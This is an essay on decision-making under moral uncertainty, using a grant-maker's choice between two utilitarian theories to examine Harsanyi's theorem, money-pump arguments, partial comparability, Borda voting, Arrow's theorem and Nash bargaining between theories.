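In the theorem, several parties, such as people or moral theories, each rank gambles, meaning possible outcomes with probabilities attached. Someone then draws up an overall ranking on their behalf. Harsanyi assumes that the parties' rankings and the overall ranking all obey expected utility theory. He also assumes that if one gamble is at least as good as another for every party, it is at least as good overall, and that if it is also better for some party, it is better overall. It follows that the overall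 score is a weighted sum of the parties' scores. The ratio between two parties' weights is an exchange rate.

Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. Completeness means that, of any two gambles, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence means that mixing each of two gambles with the same chance of a third never changes which is better. Continuity means that if one gamble is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second.

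### Why the scores have to add up

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a proof for two people that needs very little mathematics. Ann and Bob will each receive a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0 on each person's scale. An apple scores *a* for Ann if getting it for certain is as good for her as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. A strawberry's score for Bob, *s*, is defined in the same way. On the overall scale, the outcome where both get bananas scores 1 and the outcome where both get coconuts scores 0.

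In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The tosses are equally good for each of them, and therefore equally good overall. The overall score of a toss is the average of the scores of its two outcomes. Since the outcome with two coconuts scores 0, the outcome with the apple and the strawberry must score as much as the two outcomes of the second toss added together.

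We still have to score the one-sided outcomes. Let *w* be the overall score when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's ranking matters, so an apple for Ann scores *aw*. Likewise, if *v* is the overall score when Bob gets a banana and Ann a coconut, then a strawberry for Bob scores *sv*. Together, the apple and the strawberry score *aw* + *sv*, a weighted sum.

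The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. This is harmless for fruit, but it can fail for Abdullah's two theories, because a project that helps humans raises both theories' scores at once. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a proof that doesn't need this assumption. It treats each party's scores over a finite list of outcomes as a vector. If the overall scores were not a weighted sum of the parties' vectors plus a constant, one could shift the probabilities so that the overall expected score changed while every party's stayed the same, which the unanimity premise forbids. The weights therefore still exist, although more than one set may fit.

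### Weights exist, but which ones?

In Ann and Bob's case, the only constraint on *w* and *v* is that they add up to 1. Every premise is satisfied if both are 0.5, which makes a unit on Ann's scale worth one unit on Bob's, but also if *w* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.1, which makes it worth nine units on Bob's.

Broome thought that the theorem presupposes comparisons between people, while Richard Jeffrey thought that we can derive them from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Jacob Nebel, who argues that it neither presupposes nor implies them. Harsanyi himself compared the weights to subjective probabilities, since a rational person must act as if he assigned probabilities to hypotheses even when he lacks the evidence to assign them objectively. On that view, Abdullah must act as if he could compare his theories' units, even if there is no fact about how they compare.

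In *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, Hänni and Popper (2023) apply the theorem to moral theories by treating them as parties on whose behalf a person decides. They conclude that any rational way of handling moral uncertainty must give the same verdicts as maximising a weighted sum of the choiceworthiness that the theories assign to each option, whatever reasoning the person uses.

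This hardly constrains a single decision. Abdullah may fund cash transfers, leaflets or disease eradication, because each has the highest total at some rate. He may even follow his favourite theory and give the others a weight of zero, although under the stricter half of the unanimity premise he must then let the others break its ties. The constraint arises when he makes several decisions, which must "hang together" by maximising the same sum. Normalising over the available options violates this requirement. It gave Abdullah a rate of 1 for three applications and 0.14 once the rat research was added, although his theories had not changed.

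The weights may change when Abdullah learns something about morality. Hänni and Popper treat moral intuitions as evidence that theories predict more or less well. Suppose Abdullah starts with equal weights and asks himself whether harming a rat is wrong. His intuitions may mislead him, so the probability that he has the intuition that it is wrong is 0.9 under the all-species theory and 0.3 under the humans-only theory. If he has the intuition, the all-species theory should now carry three times the weight of the other. This is ordinary learning about which theory is true, and it doesn't explain where the initial weights came from. Because each weight combines a credence with the worth of a unit, the theorem gives no way to separate the two.

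Doing without theories doesn't avoid the difficulty either. To avoid comparing theories, Jennifer Rose Carr has proposed spreading credence over normative hypotheses too limited to count as theories. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, defends a way to carry out her method but argues that anyone using the method still has to justify comparisons of value.

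### The fungibility theorem

Harsanyi's theorem is of little use to someone whose overall ranking already breaks the axioms. *A fungibility theorem*, an essay built on a result of Stuart Armstrong's, starts instead from a list of things that one person cares about, such as her own welfare, her family's and that of all mammals. She can put a number on each, and wants more of each if the others stay the same, but has no settled way of trading them off.

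Suppose a person chooses a policy, a plan for the rest of her life that covers everything she might observe. She can also choose between two policies at random, so any average of their expected scores is available to her. The theorem is that if no available policy does better than hers on one value without doing worse on another, then hers maximises some weighted sum of the values, with no negative weights. If her policy maximises no such sum, she could have more of something she cares about without giving up any of the rest. The ratios between the weights are exchange rates between her values, and they can be used, for example, to value an hour of her time.

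One commenter objected that a method can always pick efficient options yet need different weights for different sets of options, so efficiency alone is no reason to maximise a sum with fixed weights. Another replied that fixed weights do fit if we assess the method as a whole, given probabilities for the choices that will come up. But then the weights that improve on the decision-maker's current policy depend on those probabilities, and it isn't clear whether she should base the probabilities on her present beliefs or earlier ones.

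An exchange rate can also fit a choice without explaining it. Abdullah could draw lots between cash transfers and disease eradication, since that lottery is on the Pareto frontier. The only rate that fits this choice is *k* = 0.2, but at that rate both projects and every lottery between them have the same total, so knowing it wouldn't have given him a reason to draw lots.

### What inconsistent rates cost

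Suppose someone has 5 units of X and 5 of Y. He gives up 1 X for 2 Y, and later gives up 3 Y for 1 X. He now has 5 X and 4 Y, one Y fewer than he started with. In the first trade he acted as if one X were worth at most 2 Y, and in the second as if it were worth at least 3 Y. If he had used any fixed rate, he would have refused at least one of the trades.

However, the example doesn't show that his rate must be constant. Suppose he ranks what he holds by multiplying the two amounts. He starts at 25 and accepts the first trade, which brings him to 4 × 7 = 28. He refuses the second because it would bring him down to 5 × 4 = 20. For small trades, one X is worth one Y to him at the start and 1.75 Y after the first trade. He can't trade his way to less than he started with, because he has a single ranking of everything he might hold and it never puts less above more. The step from a single ranking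 to a fixed rate depends on the premises about gambles.

### Living without a complete ranking

A person whose rate is only roughly fixed doesn't have a single ranking of this kind. Suppose he thinks that one X is worth somewhere between 1 and 4 Y, and that no more exact rate is correct. Neither trade is then better or worse than refusing it, so it seems that he may accept both and lose a unit of Y. His preferences violate completeness, and this loss is the usual reason for thinking that violating it is irrational.

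Gustafsson (2022) admits in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this case is weak, because nothing forces the person to accept both trades. But Gustafsson argues that a sensible person would refuse the first trade as a precaution, since it can't lead to anything he prefers to what he has and might lead to something worse. An exploiter can then take advantage of his caution. The table adapts Gustafsson's example to the same person, who starts with 5 X and 5 Y and knows every stage in advance.

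| Stage | If he stops here | If he goes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 X and 4.5 Y | stage 2 |
| 2 | 5 X and 4 Y | stage 3 |
| 3 | 4 X and 7 Y | stage 4 |
| 4 | 4 X and 6.5 Y | 5 X and 5 Y |

He works backwards from the end. At stage 4 he might choose either option, because neither is better at every rate between 1 and 4. Going on from stage 3 therefore can't lead to anything he prefers to stopping there with 4 X and 7 Y, and it might leave him with 4 X and 6.5 Y, which is worse. So he would stop at stage 3. This means that at stage 2 he is choosing between 4 X with 7 Y and 5 X with 4 Y, and he might choose either. Going on from stage 1 might therefore leave him with 5 X and 4 Y, so as a precaution he stops at once with 5 X and 4.5 Y. He has given up half a unit of Y, when he could have kept everything by going on to the end.

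But he can avoid the loss without finding a rate. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about whether advanced artificial agents must maximise expected utility, proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. In the two-trade case, he has turned down 5 X and 5 Y, so he won't choose 5 X and 4 Y. In the four-stage case, the policy rules out stopping at stage 2 or stage 4, because each offers less than he could have had at an earlier stage. Going on from stage 1 then leads either to 4 X and 7 Y or back to 5 X and 5 Y, so he has no reason to pay.

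If he knows what is coming and his preferences are transitive, the policy never makes him act against a preference. He turns down an option only if a later one is no worse in his view, and he can still choose that one when he reaches it.

*Money-Pump Arguments* includes the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still available, which rules this policy out. By the time of the second trade, the original 5 X and 5 Y are gone, and letting them influence the decision looks like the sunk cost fallacy. This is a good objection to someone whose values already rank the remaining options, but it is much weaker against someone whose values permit either, because he has to choose somehow and may as well choose in a way that avoids a loss. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, likewise conclude that the small-improvement argument and its relatives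 need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

The policy leaves less freedom than it seems to. Suppose Abdullah funds cash transfers this year instead of disease eradication, a choice that fits only a *k* of 0.2 or less. Next year he can choose between cash transfers again, the leaflets, and the slightly weaker disease programme from the earlier two-year example. The policy rules out the disease programme because, as in that example, he could have done better on both theories by funding disease eradication first and cash transfers second.

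The leaflets would bring his two-year total to 30 on the all-species scale and 10 on the humans-only scale, and no other pair of grants beats that on both. But if he had funded disease eradication this year and planned to toss a coin next year between cash transfers and leaflets, his expected scores would have been 30 and 14, which is equal on the first scale and better on the second. If lotteries count among the options he turned down, cash transfers are the only choice left, and they are also the only choice that fits a *k* of 0.2 or less. He didn't need a rate to make the first choice, but that choice limits the rates that his later choices can fit.

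Economists have also worked out what remains of Harsanyi's theorem without completeness. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, allow gaps in both the parties' rankings and the overall ranking. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) uses the same model, in which one gamble is at least as good as another for a party only if it scores at least as high on every utility function the party finds plausible. The result is a set of weighted sums instead of a single one. For Abdullah, a narrow set corresponds to a rough range of exchange rates. If the set includes every positive rate, he can still reject the rat research, but he can't rank the other three applications.

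### Independence and agreement over gambles

Rules that favour balanced outcomes can violate independence. Suppose option C scores 4 on each of two objectives, A scores 9 and 1, and B scores 1 and 9. Someone who multiplies scores gives C 16 and A and B 9 each, so he prefers C to both. But a coin toss between A and B has expected scores of 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so he prefers the toss to C. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because independence implies that an option better than both A and B is also better than any gamble between them. Hänni and Popper point out that the Nash bargaining rule, which multiplies each theory's gain over a fallback, violates independence and no other premise.

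This too can lead to a loss. Suppose he takes the toss and then someone offers him 3.9 on both objectives. He accepts whichever way the coin has landed, because 3.9 × 3.9 is more than 9, and he ends up worse on both objectives than if he had chosen C. The policy of not choosing anything worse than an option already turned down would make him refuse the offer. So a breach of independence need not be costly either, provided that he may take account of what he gave up. Those who deny this will see it as a strong reason to accept independence. (Peter Diamond's objection, that a coin toss can be fairer than either of its outcomes, is a separate reason to doubt the axiom.)

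He could keep independence by multiplying the scores of each final outcome before averaging over the coin. The toss then gets 9 and C gets 16, so he chooses C. But the toss has a higher expected score on both objectives, so choosing C violates unanimity. Some philosophers, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, accept unanimity when outcomes are certain but not for gambles. One reason is that the toss is sure to leave one objective with a score of 1, and nobody yet knows which. This is reasonable to care about when a choice is momentous and happens only once. It is harder to defend as a habit, since someone who chose C over the toss a hundred times would get 400 on each objective, when he could have expected about 500.

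Agreement over gambles also counts for less when the parties disagree about the facts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler note that Harsanyi's framework assumes everyone faces the same lotteries. If Ann is 90 per cent sure that a horse will win and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will lose, both may favour a bet between them, but only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. This problem matters less for moral theories, because Abdullah can apply his own beliefs about the facts to all of them.

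One can favour balance while keeping every premise by building it into the parties' own scales. The theorem adds up utilities, which need not be proportional to well-being. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, utility is the square root of well-being, so two people with five units each have a total utility of about 4.47, while one person with ten and another with none have about 3.16. But this requires each person to be cautious about gambles with their own well-being, preferring five units for certain to an even chance of ten or nothing. Abdullah can't use this approach because his theories rank gambles by expected total well-being, which involves no such caution.

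### Which claims about missing rates survive

Giving one objective absolute priority violates a different axiom, continuity. Suppose the humans-only score always comes first. Scoring 10 for humans and 0 for animals is then worse than scoring 10 for both, but better than scoring 9 for humans and 10 for animals. No gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one, because any chance of losing the human point outweighs any gain for animals. Gustafsson claims to have money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, but only "almost" a money-pump argument for continuity. Someone who gives one objective priority has a complete and consistent ranking, so no series of trades can make him pay for what he could have kept. Hänni also doubts whether duty-based theories supply the kind of rankings the theorem requires.

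If all of Harsanyi's premises were requirements of rationality, they would rule out all but the mildest of the four readings of "no exchange rate", on which there is a definite rate that nobody knows. But people who think the rate is rough or absent reject completeness, and they can avoid the losses that are supposed to show that they are wrong. Absolute priority also remains possible, because continuity has the weakest support of the four premises. Abdullah can therefore still believe that his theories have no exchange rate. But if he judges each year's applications without considering his earlier choices, he may end up with less on both theories than he could have had.

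## What can be decided from each objective's own ranking?

Even without an exchange rate, Abdullah knows how each of his theories ranks the four applications. All-species utilitarianism puts vegan leaflets (a2) first, then disease eradication (a3), cash transfers (a1) and migraine research on rats (a4). Humans-only utilitarianism puts cash transfers first and disease eradication second, with the other two tied for last.

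The most cautious way to use these rankings is Pareto dominance, which rejects an option only if another is at least as good under every theory and better under at least one. Anyone who takes both theories seriously has little reason to object to this. But it rules out only a4, because the two theories rank the other three applications in opposite orders. Adding a third theory would rarely rule out more, since one option would then have to do at least as well as another on three rankings instead of two.

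### A range of rates

Abdullah can narrow the choice further if he is willing to say roughly how the theories' units compare. If he is confident that *k* is between 0.5 and 1.5, only disease eradication remains, because it has the highest total everywhere between the switching points of 0.2 and 1.8. If he can say only that *k* is between 0.1 and 3, all three applications remain, because each has the highest total at some rate in that range.

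The economist Amartya Sen studied this approach for comparisons of people's welfare and called it partial comparability. One option counts as better than another if its total is higher at every admissible rate. If all positive rates are admissible, this test is hardly more than Pareto dominance. If only one rate is admissible, every pair of options can be ranked. Narrowing the range of rates can add comparisons but never removes any.

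However, comparing options in pairs can keep too many of them. Suppose a fifth application scores 12 on the all-species scale and 9.4 on the humans-only scale, and *k* is between 0.1 and 3. The new project beats disease eradication when *k* is below about 0.13, and beats cash transfers when *k* is above 0.3, so no single rival beats it at every rate. But at each rate in the range, at least one of those two rivals beats it, so Abdullah should reject the project. A coin toss between cash transfers and disease eradication also has a higher expected score than the project on both theories.

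When several options remain, Abdullah still has to choose. Eckersley (2019) considers this problem in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. He argues that AI systems and bureaucracies that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not use an objective function that ranks every pair of outcomes. One alternative is a partial order, which leaves some pairs incomparable. A system faced with such a pair could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do more research. He admits that none of these is ideal.

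His other proposal is an uncertain ordering, which gives the probability that one option is better than another. Suppose Abdullah thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that *k* is below 0.2, a 60 per cent chance that it is between 0.2 and 1.8, and a 15 per cent chance that it is above 1.8. Disease eradication then has a 75 per cent chance of being better than cash transfers and an 85 per cent chance of being better than the leaflets. One rule Eckersley suggests is to choose the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a large enough margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. Here disease eradication leads cash transfers by 60 per cent to 25 per cent.

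This rule decides more than a partial order does, but it ignores how much better each option might be. If *k* is above 1.8, it could be 2 or 1,000, and the rule treats both the same.

Eckersley also proves that uncertainty can't be limited to one comparison. He starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, in which attractive principles together imply a circular ranking. For example, three principles might imply that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Any complete ranking violates at least one of these principles, so the probabilities of violating each one add up to at least 1, and at least one principle has a probability of a third or more of being violated. With *n* principles in the circle, that minimum is 1/*n*. Someone who uses a partial order must leave at least two of the comparisons open. If A is definitely better than B, and B than C, then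 A is definitely better than C, so A and C can't be incomparable.

### My favourite theory

Abdullah could avoid comparing units by following his favourite theory, the one he has most credence in. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended a refined version of this rule. It settles almost every choice. Abdullah funds the leaflets if he has 51 per cent credence in the all-species theory, but cash transfers if he has 49 per cent. He never funds disease eradication, although it comes second on both theories and is only one unit behind cash transfers on the humans-only scale.

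A common objection is that this ignores stakes. A 51 per cent credence that an act is slightly better outweighs a 49 per cent credence that it is gravely wrong, as also happens with normalisation over two options. MacAskill and colleagues consider this reckless.

This objection assumes we can compare a slight wrong on one theory with a grave wrong on another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that being sensitive to stakes is in tension with avoiding such comparisons. Someone who thinks no exchange rate exists can therefore reject the objection.

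But "my favourite theory" has trouble even when we use only rankings. MacAskill and colleagues describe Julia, a judge who is very confident that a murder defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die. She could also convict him or order a retrial. She has 35 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal. She has 34 per cent in a version of common-sense morality that ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction, and 31 per cent in a duty-based theory that ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction. If she follows her favourite theory, she will convict, even though conviction is the worst option according to theories with 65 per cent of her credence and a retrial is first or second on all three.

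"My favourite theory" also depends on how we count theories. Suppose Sophie has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which requires her to kill one person to save ten, and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids it. She then realises that there are two slightly different versions of utilitarianism, and gives each 30 per cent. Both versions still require her to kill, but her favourite theory is now the one that forbids it.

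Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as one if you are certain that you will never face a choice on which they disagree. But this test divides theories very finely. Suppose Tracy has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to worse-off people matter more. The versions differ only in how much more they count such benefits in rare cases. She must do what utilitarianism recommends even when all 98 versions agree that doing so is wrong.

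She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, a rule called "my favourite option". That rule gives the same answer however we count the theories. But under it, Julia would still have to convict, and Abdullah would still never fund disease eradication.

### Borda voting

When theories only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues propose treating the choice as an election and using the Borda rule. An option's score on each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. You multiply each score by your credence in the theory, add up the results and choose the option with the highest sum. In Julia's case, a retrial gets 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60, so she orders a retrial.

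The table applies the method to Abdullah's applications, assuming he has equal credence in his two theories. The two middle columns give the scores when all four applications are available.

| Application | All-species | Humans-only | Average with a4 | Average without a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, cash transfers | −1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| a2, vegan leaflets | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a3, disease eradication | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
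| a4, migraine research on rats | −3 | −2 | −2.5 | not available |

Cash transfers and disease eradication tie for first place. If a4 is unavailable, all three remaining applications tie. This is because cash transfers and disease eradication each gain a point on every theory for beating a4, but the leaflets only tie with a4 on the humans-only theory.

The hopeless option, a4, also affects the result when his credences are unequal. When it is available, disease eradication wins if his credence in the all-species theory is between 50 and 60 per cent. Without it, disease eradication never wins outright, because cash transfers win below 50 per cent and the leaflets win above it, as with "my favourite theory".

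Many people would say a3 should win the three-way choice as a compromise. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this intuition for cases where two equally likely theories rank three options in opposite orders. They reply that choosing the middle option is a form of risk aversion, and argue that if we shouldn't be risk-averse when we can compare numerical scores, we shouldn't be when we have only rankings. This reply will not persuade someone who thinks caution about bad outcomes is reasonable.

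They prefer Borda to other voting methods mainly because they think that becoming more confident in a theory should never make your choice worse by that theory's standards. Borda voting satisfies this condition, which they call Updating Consistency, because extra credence in a theory adds most to the scores of the options that the theory ranks highest.

Many voting theorists prefer methods that always choose the option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. But all such methods violate Updating Consistency. In one of the book's examples, a military commander uses such a method to choose between four plans. When her credence in one theory rises from one sixteenth to a quarter, the method then selects a plan that this theory ranks lower than her original choice.

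Like variance normalisation, Borda voting is sensitive to how we divide the options. Suppose Sophie can stop a runaway train from killing five people by flicking a switch, which kills one person, or by pushing a large man onto the track. With the credences MacAskill and colleagues give her, she should flick the switch under Borda voting. But if the switch can go left or right, with the same result, and she counts these as separate options, she should do nothing. The remedy is again to split the original option's weight between the two versions.

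Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, thinks the influence of options like a4 is plausible only if Borda scores stand in for hidden numerical information. If a theory ranks many options between two others, that may indicate a large gap between the two. But if the theory only ranks options, there is no gap to estimate.

### Arrow's theorem

A different voting method can't remove every problem of this kind. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about turning several rankings into one. Applied to moral theories, it concerns methods that take any set of rankings of three or more options and return an overall ranking that is complete and transitive. We might want such a method to meet three conditions:

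- If every theory ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how the theories rank those two. (This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
- No theory is a dictator, meaning that the overall ranking never has to follow one theory's preferences whatever the others imply.

Arrow proved that no method meets all three. Weighting theories by their credence doesn't help, because his proof doesn't assume that every voter counts equally.

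"My favourite theory" satisfies the first two conditions by making the most probable theory a dictator. Since theories can't be treated unfairly, as Sepielli points out, the objection to a dictator among theories must be that it makes bad choices, which it does for Julia and Tracy. If you were 99 per cent confident in one theory, letting it settle most choices would seem much less objectionable.

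Borda voting gives up independence. Suppose a reviewer raises a4's humans-only score to 9.5, which puts it between cash transfers and disease eradication. Both theories still rank a1 and a3 in the same order as before, but the two options' average Borda scores are now 1 and 0, so cash transfers win outright.

Voting on each pair of options separately would preserve independence, but the results can form a cycle. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, Jason is choosing between three job applicants. He has 30 per cent credence in a view that ranks them A, B, C, 30 per cent in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40 per cent in one that ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by 70 per cent to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Borda voting selects C, but if A withdraws, it selects B.

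Pareto dominance avoids Arrow's theorem by leaving some options unranked. So does Sen's partial comparability, unless the range of allowed weights is narrow enough to rank every pair. Sen showed that the theorem still holds if we use the theories' numerical scores and know the exact ratios between differences on each scale, but can't compare the scales. Range and variance normalisation give complete rankings only by violating independence, which is why adding a4 could change their results.

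Arrow's theorem takes the voters' rankings as given, so it would hold even if every voter were honest. Eckersley suggests that the theorem may not apply to AI systems, but one of his reasons, that it depends on the need to give voters an incentive to be honest, is mistaken.

### When some theories rank and others measure

Borda voting suits theories that only rank options. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Kant's ethics may be one of them. In Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it doesn't seem to make sense to ask which gap is larger. Abdullah's theories also measure how much better one option is than another, and Borda voting discards that information. Among the three serious applications, disease eradication is nine tenths of the way from worst to best on the humans-only scale, but its Borda score is halfway between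 the worst and best scores.

Someone may take seriously both theories that only rank options and theories that measure how much better one option is than another. Tarsney calls the difficulty of combining such theories the problem of structural diversity, and thinks it extends well beyond these two kinds. Some theories may only sort acts into permissible and impermissible, as an extreme libertarian view might. Others may allow infinite values, or score options on several dimensions that can't be combined. He considers three remedies.

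Structural enrichment adds information to the simpler theories. For example, MacAskill and colleagues convert rankings into Borda scores, then equalise their variance with that of theories that measure how much better one option is than another. Tarsney objects that this makes up information. It can also give a theory far too much influence. He imagines ten theories that agree that only a hundred of a million options are any good. Nine of the theories rank all the bad options, while the tenth is indifferent between them. Equalising variance makes each step in the ranking of the good options count about 58 times as much on the tenth theory as on any other. If the other nine ranked the good options in the opposite order, the tenth would still prevail with a credence of only 2 per cent.

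Structural depletion uses only the information that every theory provides. In Tarsney's example, Alice has 49 per cent credence in a theory that favours one option by 1 unit, and 49 per cent in a theory that favours the other by 100 units on the same scale. Her remaining 2 per cent is in a theory that only ranks the options and puts the first one higher. Depletion ignores the sizes of these differences, so the first option wins by 51 per cent to 49.

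Depletion can also make someone worse off on every theory. Suppose you have equal credence in three theories and face three choices. In each choice, one option is better by 1 unit on two of the theories, and the other is better by 10 units on the third. A different theory is in the minority each time. If you go by rankings, you side with the majority every time and end up with 2 units on each theory. Siding with the minority every time would have given you 10 on each. This is a serious problem for any rule that uses only rankings, and the argument doesn't compare units between theories, although it assumes that each theory adds up its scores across choices.

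Tarsney tentatively prefers multi-stage aggregation, which first combines the theories that are similar enough to combine numerically, then treats the result as a single theory alongside the rest. Suppose Abdullah has 40 per cent credence in each of his utilitarian theories, and 20 per cent in a theory that only forbids funding the leaflets and the rat research. If he chooses the option most likely to be permissible, he chooses cash transfers, which have a 60 per cent chance of being permissible because the humans-only theory and the third theory both permit them. But if he first combines the utilitarian theories using any rate between 0.5 and 1.5, they jointly favour disease eradication. The third theory permits that too, so he chooses disease eradication, which now has a 100 per cent chance of being permissible.

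MacAskill and colleagues reject this approach because it violates Updating Consistency: an option can go from losing to winning because you lose confidence in a theory that ranks it first. In their example, you have 4/9 credence in a theory that only ranks the options, in the order A, B, C. The rest of your credence is in two theories that share a scale. One has 2/9 and scores A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, and the other has 3/9 and scores them at 0, 10 and 20. Combined, these two theories favour C and hold 5/9 of your credence, so C wins. If you then lose all confidence in the theory that scores A at 20, the ranking theory holds 4/7 of your credence and A wins.

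Tarsney replies that their own method, equalising variance, has the same defect. Suppose you have 30 per cent credence in one theory and 40 per cent in a second that shares its scale. Both score option A 1 unit above option B, but the first also scores option C a billion units below B. You have the remaining 30 per cent in a third theory, on a separate scale, which scores B 1 unit above both A and C. Equalising variance shrinks the shared scale so much that B wins. If you then give up the first theory, A wins, even though that theory favoured A.

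Updating Consistency gives little reason to prefer a single stage if Tarsney is right that almost every plausible method violates it. But the result depends on which theories you combine first. If Abdullah's two utilitarian theories entered the second stage separately, cash transfers would win again.

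## Can bargaining between theories replace an exchange rate?

Two people who want different things can often agree on a plan without settling which of them cares more. Each only has to decide whether the plan is better than what will happen if they don't agree. Abdullah could similarly imagine a bargainer for each of his two theories. This would take into account how much better one option is than another on each theory's scale, which rankings leave out, without comparing the two scales.

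Nick Bostrom suggested something like this in 2006 and described it briefly in 2009. He imagined a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and you do what they decide. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, add a voting rule under which the delegates believe a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to offer the others a compromise. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so an option with hardly any support can't win by luck.

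Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most. She has 40 per cent credence in a theory on which only human welfare counts, 30 per cent in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent in a rule against eating pork. The pie is the best option on her favourite theory, and the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her moral parliament would choose the curry, which is permissible on theories with only 30 per cent of her credence, because no delegate would strongly object to it. This seems sensible, but they reach it by guessing how the delegates would negotiate, since their rules don't specify this.

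### The Nash product

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out the voting and use a precise rule for the bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargaining between people. You start by choosing a disagreement point, the fallback if the bargainers fail to agree. An option's gain on a theory is its score minus the fallback's score. You set aside any option with a negative gain on some theory, raise each remaining gain to the power of your credence in the theory, and multiply. With two theories, you choose the option with the highest value of

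(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂

where *u* is the option's score, *d* is the fallback's score and *p* is your credence. This is the Nash product. If your credences are equal, you can leave out the exponents without changing the order of the options.

The theories' units don't affect the choice. If you multiply every all-species score by ten, the all-species gains also grow tenfold, so every option's product grows by the same factor, 10^*p*₁, and the order stays the same. Zero points don't matter either, because adding 100 to every score also adds 100 to the fallback's score, so the gains stay the same. Splitting a theory into two copies also changes nothing, since two copies with a credence of 0.3 each have the same effect as one with 0.6. This is an advantage over "my favourite theory".

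Taking logarithms shows what kind of rule this is. The option with the highest product also has the highest value of

*p*₁ log(*u*₁ − *d*₁) + *p*₂ log(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

so you are maximising the expected logarithm of the gain. Changing a theory's units now adds the same constant to every option. The logarithm rises more and more slowly, so doubling a gain from 1 to 2 counts for as much as doubling it from 10 to 20. Giving a little to a theory that has gained almost nothing is therefore worth a lot.

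Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two theories, lotteries between them are available, and the fallback if bargaining fails is (0, 0). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that bargaining selects the compromise, (0.7, 0.7), whenever your credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. "My favourite theory" would never choose it. But maximising expected choiceworthiness, with the two scales treated as having the same units, selects the compromise over exactly the same range.

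The two rules differ when one theory is more probable than that. At a credence of 0.8 in the first theory, expected choiceworthiness favours (1, 0), while the Nash rule selects a lottery with a one-third chance of (1, 0) and a two-thirds chance of the compromise. The Nash rule can't select (1, 0) with certainty, because a gain of zero on either theory makes the product zero, however little credence that theory has.

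Multiplying the theories' gains causes trouble if you have any credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. No option gains anything on that theory, so every product is zero. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, lists this among the open problems and says that the rule falls "near-silent". You could leave such theories out of the bargaining, which seems harmless because they favour no option over any other.

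### Where the bargaining starts

When people bargain, their circumstances usually determine what happens if the talks fail. Theories don't negotiate, so someone has to choose the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possible fallbacks without settling on one. The table applies four of them to Abdullah's applications, assuming equal credence and a score of 0 for making no grant.

| Fallback | Score (all-species, humans-only) | Choice |
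|---|---|---|
| Lowest score on each theory, all four applications | (−50, 0) | a1, cash transfers |
| Lowest score on each theory, Pareto frontier only | (10, 0) | a3, disease eradication |
| No grant | (0, 0) | a3, disease eradication |
| An even chance of each theory's favourite | (15, 5) | a lottery, mostly a3 |

With a fallback of (10, 0), disease eradication wins. It gains 5 and 9, for a product of 45, while cash transfers and vegan leaflets each gain nothing on one theory, so their products are zero. If the fallback is (−50, 0) instead, cash transfers win. They gain 60 and 10, for a product of 600, while disease eradication gains 65 and 9, for 585. The lower fallback comes from the migraine research on rats, so an application with no chance of winning has changed the winner, as it did under normalisation.

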